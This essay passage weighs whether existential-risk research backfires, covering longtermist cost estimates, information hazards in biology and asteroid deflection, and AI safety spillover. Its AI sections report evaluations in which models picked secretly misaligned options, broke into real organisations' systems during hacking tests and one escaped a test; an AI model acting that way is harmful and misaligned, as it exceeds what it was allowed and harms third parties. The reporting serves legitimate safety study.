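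He begins with Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. The danger recurs, but the calculation assumes that humanity faces it once and is then safe for a billion years. If the risk in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>, and a billion years is ten million centuries. *r* must be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%. This seemingly tiny reduction therefore requires the risk per century to fall about a hundred thousandfold and stay there, which people alive today can hardly arrange.

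The second mistake is to forget that removing one threat leaves the others in place. If existential risk is a constant *r* per century, humanity can expect to complete (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries, which is 4 if the risk is 20% and 99 if it is 1%. If a researcher removes all existential risk for the next hundred years but changes nothing afterwards, the expected number rises to 1/*r*, which is 5 or 100. The gain is one century in both cases. With ten billion people alive, that is worth about ten billion lives of a hundred years each, which is an enormous amount of good but only a millionth of Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup>.

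Thorstad applies both corrections to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined spending $250 billion on biosecurity to cut the risk of a biological extinction by 1% of its current level, and estimated that risk in three ways. Thorstad assumes that other risks remain and that the spending lowers the biological risk for only one century.

| Biological risk per century | Original cost per life-year | Corrected, if total risk is 20% per century | Corrected, if total risk is 1% per century |
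|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | up to $5 | $250 to $1,000 | $13 to $50 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

The best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100. After the corrections, biosecurity costs less than that only if the biological risk is high and the total risk is low. The $13 figure can't be right, because it assumes a 2% biological risk within a 1% total risk, but the $50 figure is coherent. The table also shows that, on this model, removing any one risk is worth less when the total risk is higher, which runs against the argument that reducing risk is urgent because the future is very dangerous.

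Thorstad's third complaint is that longtermists often assume there will be as many people as the available resources can support, yet birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer. Space settlement might also be slow. A published *Summary* of his argument considers a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, supposing that each new planet takes a thousand years to colonise. The model then favours reducing existential risk only if the chance of extinction stays below about 0.145% per century, a limit almost ten times stricter than without that assumption.

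When people choose which risk to work on by ranking many threats with unreliable estimates, they have probably overestimated the one that comes top. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* simulates this and finds a median overestimate of more than 50,000 times for the top threat. According to the post, this figure is highly uncertain and could be wrong by orders of magnitude in either direction. It would therefore be a mistake to divide anyone's estimate by 50,000, but the bias is real and gets worse as the estimates get noisier.

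### The longtermist replies

The most important reply is that the risk may not stay constant. Many longtermists think humanity is passing through a "time of perils", when the risk is high but will later fall to a permanently low level. Thorstad doubts this and mostly leaves it out of the paper, but longtermists don't have to be sure of it. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

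If surviving this century gives humanity a 1% chance of entering a safe era containing Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives, survival is worth at least 10<sup>14</sup> lives in expectation. That is ten thousand times the ten billion in the constant-risk calculation. Thorstad's arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on how likely lasting safety is, and nobody has good evidence about that.

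The same post argues that even a constant risk could be much lower than critics assume. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. Humanity would last about 1,000 years on average at Stern's rate, and about 10,000 at a tenth of that rate. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect about 5,500 years, because the longer future accounts for most of the average.

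More replies came in a forum discussion that Mathers (2025) opened with *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. On population, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and that no clear group opposes them. He also expected low fertility to end eventually, because people who have more children pass on whatever inclines them to have more. Mathers made the fair methodological point that someone who looks hard for errors that inflate an estimate may miss those that shrink it.

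The economist Philip Trammell replied to a different paper, in which Thorstad argues that long-term effects dominate in only a few kinds of decision. Trammell's counterexample is asteroid monitoring. If a donation to it does more good in the long run than a donation to the best global health charity does in the short run, then anyone with a dollar to give away faces a decision in which the long run dominates. Other participants objected that most longtermists instead fund work on AI, where the effects are much harder to predict. Trammell said he was defending only the narrower claim, so his example is little help in judging whether a career in AI safety is a good use of money.

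### What does a misdirected career cost?

A researcher who earns $100,000 a year for 40 years costs $4 million, not counting offices or equipment. Thorstad cites a 2021 GiveWell estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, $4 million could save 800 lives, or 500 if saving a life cost $8,000.

Funding a researcher whose work achieves nothing does net harm only if the money would otherwise have gone to something like bed nets. If a donor who has always supported malaria charities pays her salary instead, about 800 people die who would have lived. More often, the money probably comes from a funder that has already set it aside for existential risk and would have given it to another applicant. The loss is then whatever that applicant would have achieved, which may also be nothing. If the researcher could have earned the same salary elsewhere and donated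 it, but wouldn't have, the 800 lives are a missed opportunity rather than a harm.

A small benefit would justify the cost, even for someone who ignores future generations. About eight billion people are alive today, so lowering the chance that they all die by one in ten million saves 800 lives in expectation. A much smaller reduction would be enough for a longtermist. But no one can measure a change of that size, so a donor who pays for the career has to rely on arguments about whether it helped, and people in the field write many of those arguments.

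## Can studying or describing a danger bring it about?

A researcher who correctly works out how a catastrophe might happen, and explains it clearly so that others can prevent it, also explains it to people who would like to cause one. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) named this problem and defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, because the information causes harm or helps someone cause it. Bostrom set aside false information, which can also hurt people, because many of the ways it does so are obvious.

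He sorted these hazards partly by what passes from one person to another:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. A capable team may need nothing more, and sometimes it helps them just to learn that a thing is possible.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that is already public.

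Attention hazards are the kind that matters most for longtermist researchers, because few of them work in laboratories. They mostly read published work and try to decide which threats are worst. Their reports can create an attention hazard even if everything in them was already available. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm for one that works, and a careful ranking of a country's greatest weaknesses saves him much of that search.

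Bostrom acknowledged that thinking about existential risk might do more harm than good, though he added that "one likes to believe" it reduces risk on balance. He didn't try to measure how common or serious information hazards are.

### One method is enough

Publishing a list of weaknesses can help an attacker even if governments fix most of them, because the attacker needs only one that still works. Suppose a report describes 20 weaknesses, and governments have a 95% chance of fixing each one in time. If the fixes are independent, the chance that they fix all 20 is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. That leaves a 64% chance that at least one weakness stays open after the report has made it public.

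But the attacker also has to get through every stage of a plot. He must choose a method, recruit people who can carry it out, get what they need and avoid the police. If there are six stages and he has a 50% chance at each, he succeeds 1.6% of the time. A warning that guarantees success at choosing a method doubles this to 3.1%, but the plot still fails about 97% of the time. The harm a warning does therefore depends on whether choosing a method was what held the attacker back.

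### The al-Qaeda memo

The best-known evidence for an attention hazard comes from two computers that Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan. The seller said they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's deputy leader, sent Atif in April 1999 after reading a book on biological weapons. Zawahiri wrote that despite the weapons' extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to ..." by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make. The two men started a programme the following month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

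This is unusually direct evidence, because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the influence of Western experts. But it is much weaker evidence that the warnings changed what al-Qaeda did later. The group had set up a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. Former CIA director George Tenet traced al-Qaeda's interest to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that al-Zawahiri ran the anthrax project alongside attempts to get a nuclear weapon, probably as another way to achieve the same result. A group that wanted to kill as many people as possible would probably have considered biological weapons eventually, though the warnings may have made it do so sooner.

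Nobody knows which warnings al-Zawahiri meant. He may have meant a television appearance in November 1997, when the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar to show how small an amount of anthrax would threaten Washington. A photograph of it allegedly turned up in Afghanistan. If he meant that appearance, the warning was a politician's stunt, though politicians get such material from experts.

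The programme failed. Al-Zawahiri dropped his first scientist in 2000, and the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory the following year. The Combating Terrorism Center emphasises that even well-funded state programmes had struggled with weapons of this kind, so anyone who called them simple to make was exaggerating. An exaggerated warning isn't strictly an information hazard, because the information isn't true. The exaggeration might even have led al-Qaeda to waste time on weapons it couldn't make, though nobody should rely on that happening again.

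### Horsepox

In January 2018, a Canadian team published an account of how it had assembled the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but a closely related virus causes smallpox, which vaccination has eradicated. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), Noyce and Evans, who had done the experiments, accepted that any method for making horsepox virus could also be used to make smallpox virus. They thought synthetic biology could probably now produce any virus, so locking up the last known smallpox samples was no longer enough.

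*PLOS Pathogens* published their article alongside three others, with an introduction by Coyne (2018), *Horsepox*. Two of the three disagree about the risk. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that publication had made smallpox technically easier to make, and that the benefits didn't justify this. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, replied that the likelihood of anyone recreating smallpox hadn't changed much. Neither was neutral, since Thiel had been the academic editor of the original paper and Inglesby had advocated changes to how journals review and publish such research.

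*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) focuses on what happened after the horsepox paper was published. The paper gave the methods, and journalists then spelled out what they implied, which spread the information far more efficiently than the paper could have done alone. The case therefore combined a data hazard in the methods, an idea hazard in the proof that the virus could be synthesized, and an attention hazard in the headlines, which publicized both. Cutting the methods from the paper would have addressed only the data hazard. Critics who explain in public why such a paper is dangerous also draw more attention to it.

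Nobody is known to have misused the work, so the dispute is over how much it added to what a capable group could already have found out. Scientists had reconstructed the poliovirus years earlier. That dispute may matter less than it seems, because the benefits look small. The team's sponsor, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, wanted to develop a new smallpox vaccine. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for this weak and the business case weaker. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. If the paper raised the chance of a similar toll by only one in a million, it would cause 300 deaths in expectation, more than a vaccine that never reaches the market would prevent.

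### Hunting for viruses

Other research is meant to find threats before they harm people. In October 2021, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched DEEP VZN, a programme to look for unknown viruses in wild animals. According to DT Next's *US shuts controversial $125 mn wildlife virus hunting programme over safety*, the agency wanted to help the world detect and prevent outbreaks. It planned to spend $125 million over five years and train people in 12 countries to collect and study viruses safely.

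Critics feared that somebody would catch one of the viruses and start the pandemic that the programme was supposed to prevent. Some officials in the Biden White House had warned of the danger early on. Senator James Risch held up the funding because he thought USAID lacked the controls to keep dangerous viruses from escaping, according to his statement on Vote Smart, *Risch on Termination of Virus Hunting Program*. Another objection was that a public list of the animal viruses most likely to cause a pandemic would help anyone who wanted to start one, as well as vaccine developers.

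USAID began winding the programme down in July 2023, according to Donovan Smith's *Biden administration quashes virus research after critics raise safety concerns* (2023). A Senate committee mentioned the decision in a budget document that month, but it received little notice until the medical journal *The BMJ* reported it in September (BMJ Group, 2023). By then the programme had received about 10% of its funding and had no permission to start field work, according to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*.

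DEEP VZN caused no outbreak and produced no list. It shows only that a programme with an entirely protective purpose worried informed people enough for them to stop it, though it is sometimes cited as an example of dangerous research. Nobody is likely to find out whether the critics were right. If they were, cancelling it was one of the better things anyone did for public health that year, but otherwise there will be fewer trained staff to respond the next time an animal virus infects people in one of those 12 countries.

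### Mirror life

Scientists considered the dangers of mirror life before anyone could create it. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such organisms might get past the defences of people, animals and plants. Some of them had been working towards creating mirror life. The group thought nobody could make a mirror bacterium for at least a decade, and called on scientists not to try.

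The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria examined the danger privately before going public. Speaking out carried a risk, because the warning put an obscure idea in headlines around the world, but the case for it was strong. The people most likely to make mirror bacteria first were well-meaning scientists who were already publishing steps towards it and would listen to a warning. A terrorist group would not have been able to use the idea for years, if ever. Silence would have let the work continue without doing much to keep the idea from anyone dangerous.

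*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) had made a similar suggestion, that scientists try to anticipate hazards before doing an experiment, ask how much the results would help good and bad actors, and release information in whatever way most disadvantages the bad ones. Most of the public argument about the horsepox work came after it was published.

The warning led some researchers to give up their plans. Nobody will know for a long time whether it also gave someone else the idea.

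### Moving asteroids

Some defences are dangerous because they can also be used to cause the disaster they are meant to prevent. In 1994, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro made this argument in *Nature* about asteroids. Far more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it, and a government that could deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. The chance of a natural impact large enough to threaten civilisation in the next century was a small fraction of 1%. Given how many madmen had come to power in the twentieth century, Sagan and Ostro thought the risk of misuse was probably greater. They supported searching for asteroids but opposed building the means to deflect them before anyone found one that was going to hit the Earth.

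The argument that a system for deflecting asteroids could be more dangerous than the asteroids themselves has become stronger over time. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across hitting the Earth at 1 in 6,000 in an average century, but only 1 in 120,000 in the next century, because astronomers have found most of these asteroids and know where they are going. A deflection system that removed this risk would still do net harm if it created a chance of more than 1 in 120,000 that someone would cause an equally bad impact. Ord considered a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely, but thought it might still be a bigger risk than a natural one.

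There are good reasons to doubt that a government would use an asteroid as a weapon, though. A government able to redirect one almost certainly has nuclear missiles, which are accurate and arrive in half an hour. An asteroid would take years, astronomers could watch it coming, and a large one would ruin the attacker's country too. Aiming an asteroid at the Earth is also much harder than deflecting one, because it requires a precise push, while almost any sufficient push will make an asteroid miss. Other governments with the same technology could then push it away again.

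These replies make a deliberate attack very unlikely, but it is hard to be confident that its probability is below 1 in 120,000. Space agencies have run modest tests. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. Waiting to build anything larger adds little risk as long as astronomers can spot dangerous asteroids decades before impact, but they would have much less warning of some comets.

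### Do stories about bad AI make AI worse?

Researchers who write about AI takeovers might make them more likely. Large language models learn mainly by predicting huge quantities of text, including papers and stories about AI systems that deceive people and seize power. A model that learns from this text how AI systems behave might then behave that way itself. Turner (2025) raised this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. Some readers objected that a clever model would work out that deception exists even if its developers removed such text from its training data. The reply was that knowing about deception is different from having learned that AI systems deceive.

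Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained fairly small models, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same kind of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents in which AI systems faced a temptation, with the systems giving in for one model and resisting for the other.

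The team then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in 4,174 situations, each with a good and a bad option. In one, a model designing its successor could build it to follow the developers' goals or, secretly, the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether what the models had learned carried over to other situations.

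| What the model read | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories about misbehaving AI made the models worse by six percentage points on questions matched to the stories and had no effect on the others. The models seem to have learned particular answers rather than a general tendency to misbehave. Stories about well-behaved AI had a far larger effect, which carried over to other questions. Removing discussion of AI also helped considerably. That is the most uncomfortable result for people who write about AI, but the filter removed all kinds of material on the subject, including science fiction, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing safety research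 alone. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance.

Before releasing a model, developers train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When the team did something similar and told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI now did better than the one without them. This may be because a model exposed to plenty of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. But when the team added the bad stories only towards the end of the initial training, some of the harm remained after the further training.

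OpenAI researchers then tried some of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models, and reported the results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, a second on 230,000 about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but gave them no safety training. On questions like those in the original experiment, the copies differed in the expected direction, but by less than in that experiment. In more realistic conversations, both copies trained on the extra documents did at least as well as the third. When the models had to carry out tasks on their own, they did not differ significantly on average. The researchers caution that they may have used too few documents or introduced them too late.

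Schmied doubts that such stories matter much, partly because later training pulls models away from them, and OpenAI's results support this. For an individual researcher, a stronger reason for doubt is the amount of other text in the training data. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of text about misbehaving AI to get their six-point effect, which is about as much text as 400,000 papers of 10,000 words each. If the effect were proportional, one paper would add about 0.000015 of a percentage point, and even less in the much larger datasets that companies use. A famous scenario that thousands of people copy and discuss would have a larger effect.

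The AI Futures Project wrote one such scenario, *AI 2027*, which was a source for the question about the successor model. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, also by the AI Futures Project, calls anything its members write "a drop in the ocean". They have an obvious interest in thinking so, but they also make the good practical point that companies can remove the stories from the training data if the problem proves serious. Persuading everybody to stop writing them would be much harder. The experiments also suggest an easier remedy, adding stories in which the AI behaves well.

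### Accidents during safety tests

Testing for a danger can cause harm more directly. Before a model is released, developers and governments give it hacking exercises to check whether it could carry out cyberattacks. These exercises are supposed to affect only simulated targets, but in the summer of 2026 several affected real ones.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations. An outside company, Irregular, had provided the test environment, and neither company had noticed the problem at the time. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model obtained login credentials at one organisation and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another model's malicious software ran on 15 real systems, and the model took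 credentials from a security company. A third model compromised another company's application.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in its own tests that July. In 10 of 122 runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Most involved an Anthropic model, and two involved an OpenAI model. AISI's *Incident Report* states that its investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

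There is much less doubt about cause here than in biology. The tests set off attacks on organisations that would otherwise have been left alone, at least for the time being. The damage so far seems small compared with the value of learning that the models would do this. But each generation of models is more capable, so a similar mistake with a later one could do far more damage. AISI acknowledged that it had once judged the risk acceptable and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough.

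### The case for openness

The same incidents also provide some of the best evidence for openness, so researchers need not keep quiet by default. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic began its own review two days later and by the next day had found all three of its incidents, the earliest from April. It could at first reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. They might never have learned of the break-ins if OpenAI had not disclosed its own.

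Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. If officials had discussed biological weapons only in secret, fewer independent scientists could have told them that they were exaggerating how easy the weapons were to make. MIRI's decision to keep most of its failed research private had a similar effect. Attempts at secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because a single person who disagrees can publish what everyone else has withheld.

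Whether a warning helps overall depends on how much it strengthens defences compared with how many attacks it inspires. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone attempts a certain kind of attack, and attempts succeed 40% of the time. The yearly chance of a successful attack is 0.8%. If publishing a warning raises the chance of an attempt to 3%, it has to bring the success rate below about 27% to be worthwhile. If better defences cut the rate to 20%, the danger falls to 0.6%. If they only cut it to 30%, the danger rises to 0.9%, even though the warning really did improve the defences. (A warning can also start a race between states, which this calculation ignores.)

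That makes openness more likely to help in software than in biology. A company can often repair a flaw within days of hearing about it, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best, and people then have to receive it. Who hears first also matters. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days before its announcement, and AISI told the software platform involved before publishing. Esvelt proposed a similar compromise for companies that make synthetic DNA. They would check orders against an encrypted list of dangerous sequences, so that outsiders could verify that the system worked as claimed but could not read the list.

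## Has work on AI safety sped up the development of dangerous AI?

Capabilities spillover can happen because AI safety researchers study the same systems that AI companies sell, so a method for making those systems behave better often makes them more useful too. It can also happen without any new method, when people who worry about AI found or fund AI companies, train their future staff, or convince others that AI will be enormously powerful.

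Faster progress is dangerous mainly because it leaves less time to prepare. If very powerful AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2031, researchers have a year less to learn how to control it, and governments have a year less to agree on rules. (Safety work can also make companies readier to release risky systems, and talk of powerful AI can start a race between states, but those are separate routes to harm.)

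### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known argument about spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model that has only learned to predict text may answer a question with a list of similar questions, because web pages often list questions together. To make it more helpful, developers show people pairs of its answers and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict those choices, then repeatedly adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers higher. People might make tens of thousands of comparisons, and the second model can then score millions of answers without further human input.

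Christiano started working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI in 2017. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate what a system does and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected trouble once systems did things that people couldn't evaluate, and he wanted a working basic version so that researchers could study how it failed. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, nearly two years after Christiano had left. By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

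In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that the work had still been worthwhile, because more ambitious alignment methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, build on RLHF, and because it is hard to interest people in the subtle ways a method might fail before anyone has built it. He also thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would develop it. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

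Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the harm was much greater. He saw RLHF as almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano gave more credit to the free, simple chat interface and to improvements in the underlying model. He said people had been underestimating language models and would soon have learned otherwise from some other product.

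Habryka and Christiano moved closer once they agreed on what to count. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, an estimate Christiano could probably accept. Christiano then estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected more of the new money to go straight into the most dangerous research.

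They had little evidence. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and had trained the later text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the later model was only modestly better, and the two may have differed in other ways. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was hostile to users in early 2023, but the claim that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF was someone's guess. Another commenter noted that the chatbot repeated itself in a way that older models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

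Habryka's best evidence that others would not have developed RLHF anyway was that, he argued, no lab focused on capabilities had built its own version before ChatGPT except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. DeepMind is a partial counterexample, because it trained a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF in 2022, but DeepMind researchers had co-written the original 2017 paper with Christiano. So there is little sign that anyone independently developed RLHF for language models between 2017 and 2022.

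Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something earlier or differently matters in either case, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. He was right about the logic. If his work brought RLHF forward by a year, he gets credit for a year of better alignment research and blame for a year of more useful AI.

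He also weakened his defence by conceding that he had expected the more ambitious methods to start working on fairly small models, when they needed models about a hundred times larger. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. But he thought the strongest case for harm was that safety-minded people had helped to train large language models at all, which was a separate matter from RLHF.

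### Newer methods

Schmied notes that people now raise the same worry about interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations (tests of what models can do).

Someone who understands how a model works may see how to build a better one. The designers of H3, a 2022 alternative to the standard architecture for language models, tested their ideas on a task from Anthropic's interpretability research. But H3 didn't replace the standard architecture, and most progress since then has come from more computing power, better data and new ways of training. Interpretability research has probably done little to speed up AI development so far, though it could do more if researchers come to understand models well enough to redesign them.

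Evaluations are riskier in one respect, because a good test for when a model has become dangerous also gives developers a target. If the test is a simulated job with automatic scoring, they can train a model on it directly. An evaluator can avoid much of this risk by keeping the tasks private and running them only on finished models, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

Christiano recommends deliberately creating small versions of failures that might become catastrophic, such as a model that behaves well until it has a chance to cheat. A reader of Christiano's post objected that the most informative examples would need the same abilities that would make a future system dangerous, so researchers would have to advance those abilities first. This objection matters less as commercial models grow more capable, because researchers can now study many of these failures in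 existing models.

The most serious dispute is over automated alignment research. Karnofsky would like to see projects that train AI systems to work as alignment researchers. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he argued that even a few months with roughly human-level AI could provide millions of person-years of work. But a system that can design and run alignment experiments can probably design and run most other AI experiments too, so whether it helps depends on what its owners ask it to do. If a company assigned 1% of its automated researchers to safety and 99% to building the next model, it would get more safety research than it has ever had but would have much less time to use it.

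### Founders and publicity

People worried about AI helped found three leading AI companies. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, had thought about the risk of extinction from AI before the company existed. The founders approached Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a 2010 conference organised by MIRI (under its earlier name). OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 with the mission of building safe AI and spreading the benefits widely. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, hoping to put more emphasis on safety.

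Publicity played a part in this, because a warning that AI could take over the world also implies that AI could be extraordinarily valuable. Some people who hear it will decide that they should build it themselves. In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI, had helped DeepMind to get funding, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky is one of Altman's fiercest critics, which may have influenced what Altman wrote, but Altman was there when OpenAI's founders made that decision.

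Warnings probably had the most effect on investment when hardly anyone took human-level AI seriously. By early 2023, investors could try ChatGPT for themselves and would have learned little from another essay about superintelligence.

It is much harder to say how much these companies sped up AI. Christiano points out that Google researchers doing ordinary work on language invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He adds that Alec Radford, at OpenAI, introduced training it first on large amounts of text, for reasons unrelated to alignment. Google could have combined the two, but was slow to scale up its own language models. OpenAI scaled up sooner, with several safety-minded people on its staff.

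Defenders of the safety movement say that critics who blame it for these companies should also credit it with most of the current research and concern about catastrophic AI risk. That is fair, but the credit doesn't automatically cancel the blame, because people could have done this research without founding the companies.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

Karnofsky also co-founded Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. In March 2017, it recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what OpenAI would do with the money. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that only tried to reduce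 risk. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, were advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement as a safety project, since it didn't seem to need the money. A comment in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* supports the second point. It describes Altman's attitude as relaxed, and rejects the idea that OpenAI might not have come into existence without the grant. (OpenAI was already more than a year old.)

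Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he didn't accept that OpenAI had been a negative force. He agreed that faster progress was bad in itself because it left less time to prepare. But he guessed that if OpenAI had not existed, another company would be doing similar things with less interest in the risks. He also thought the grant should be judged separately from OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to influence the company's early decisions.

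In a 2023 forum discussion, *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, one commenter said that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was quite likely the best it had made, because it had increased OpenAI's emphasis on alignment. The same commenter guessed that people with longtermist or effective altruist motives had brought powerful AI closer by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. The commenter still supported the grant because they thought it was responsible for few of those people being there, and that those people's influence and safety work had probably been worth the acceleration. Another participant concluded that if the estimate was anywhere near right, the grant looked even worse.

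Another commenter thought the grant had already proved worthwhile, because OpenAI had just promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to alignment over four years. A sceptic pointed out that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year, and that if OpenAI's total grew as fast, the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of that total four years later. OpenAI disbanded the alignment team in 2024.

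The board seat also gave little control. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he was back within days and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The grant probably got safety more attention at OpenAI for a few years. Its money made little difference to the pace of AI, so the case that it did harm depends on how many talented people joined OpenAI because the grant made it look like a safety organisation. Nobody has a good estimate of that number.

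### Mechanize

Epoch AI is a non-profit, funded partly by Open Philanthropy, that measures and forecasts progress in AI. In 2025, its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and two of its researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, founded Mechanize to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data that would help AI systems learn to do every kind of job. The company's goal is to automate the whole economy. According to Fortune, Holly Elmore, director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

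The accusation holds only if he was once on her side. The founders had openly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for some time, and they believed automation would make people much richer. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, said he had co-founded it to gather evidence on AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. Donors who wanted reliable forecasts got them, and *AI 2027* used Epoch's work despite disagreeing with Sevilla about the danger.

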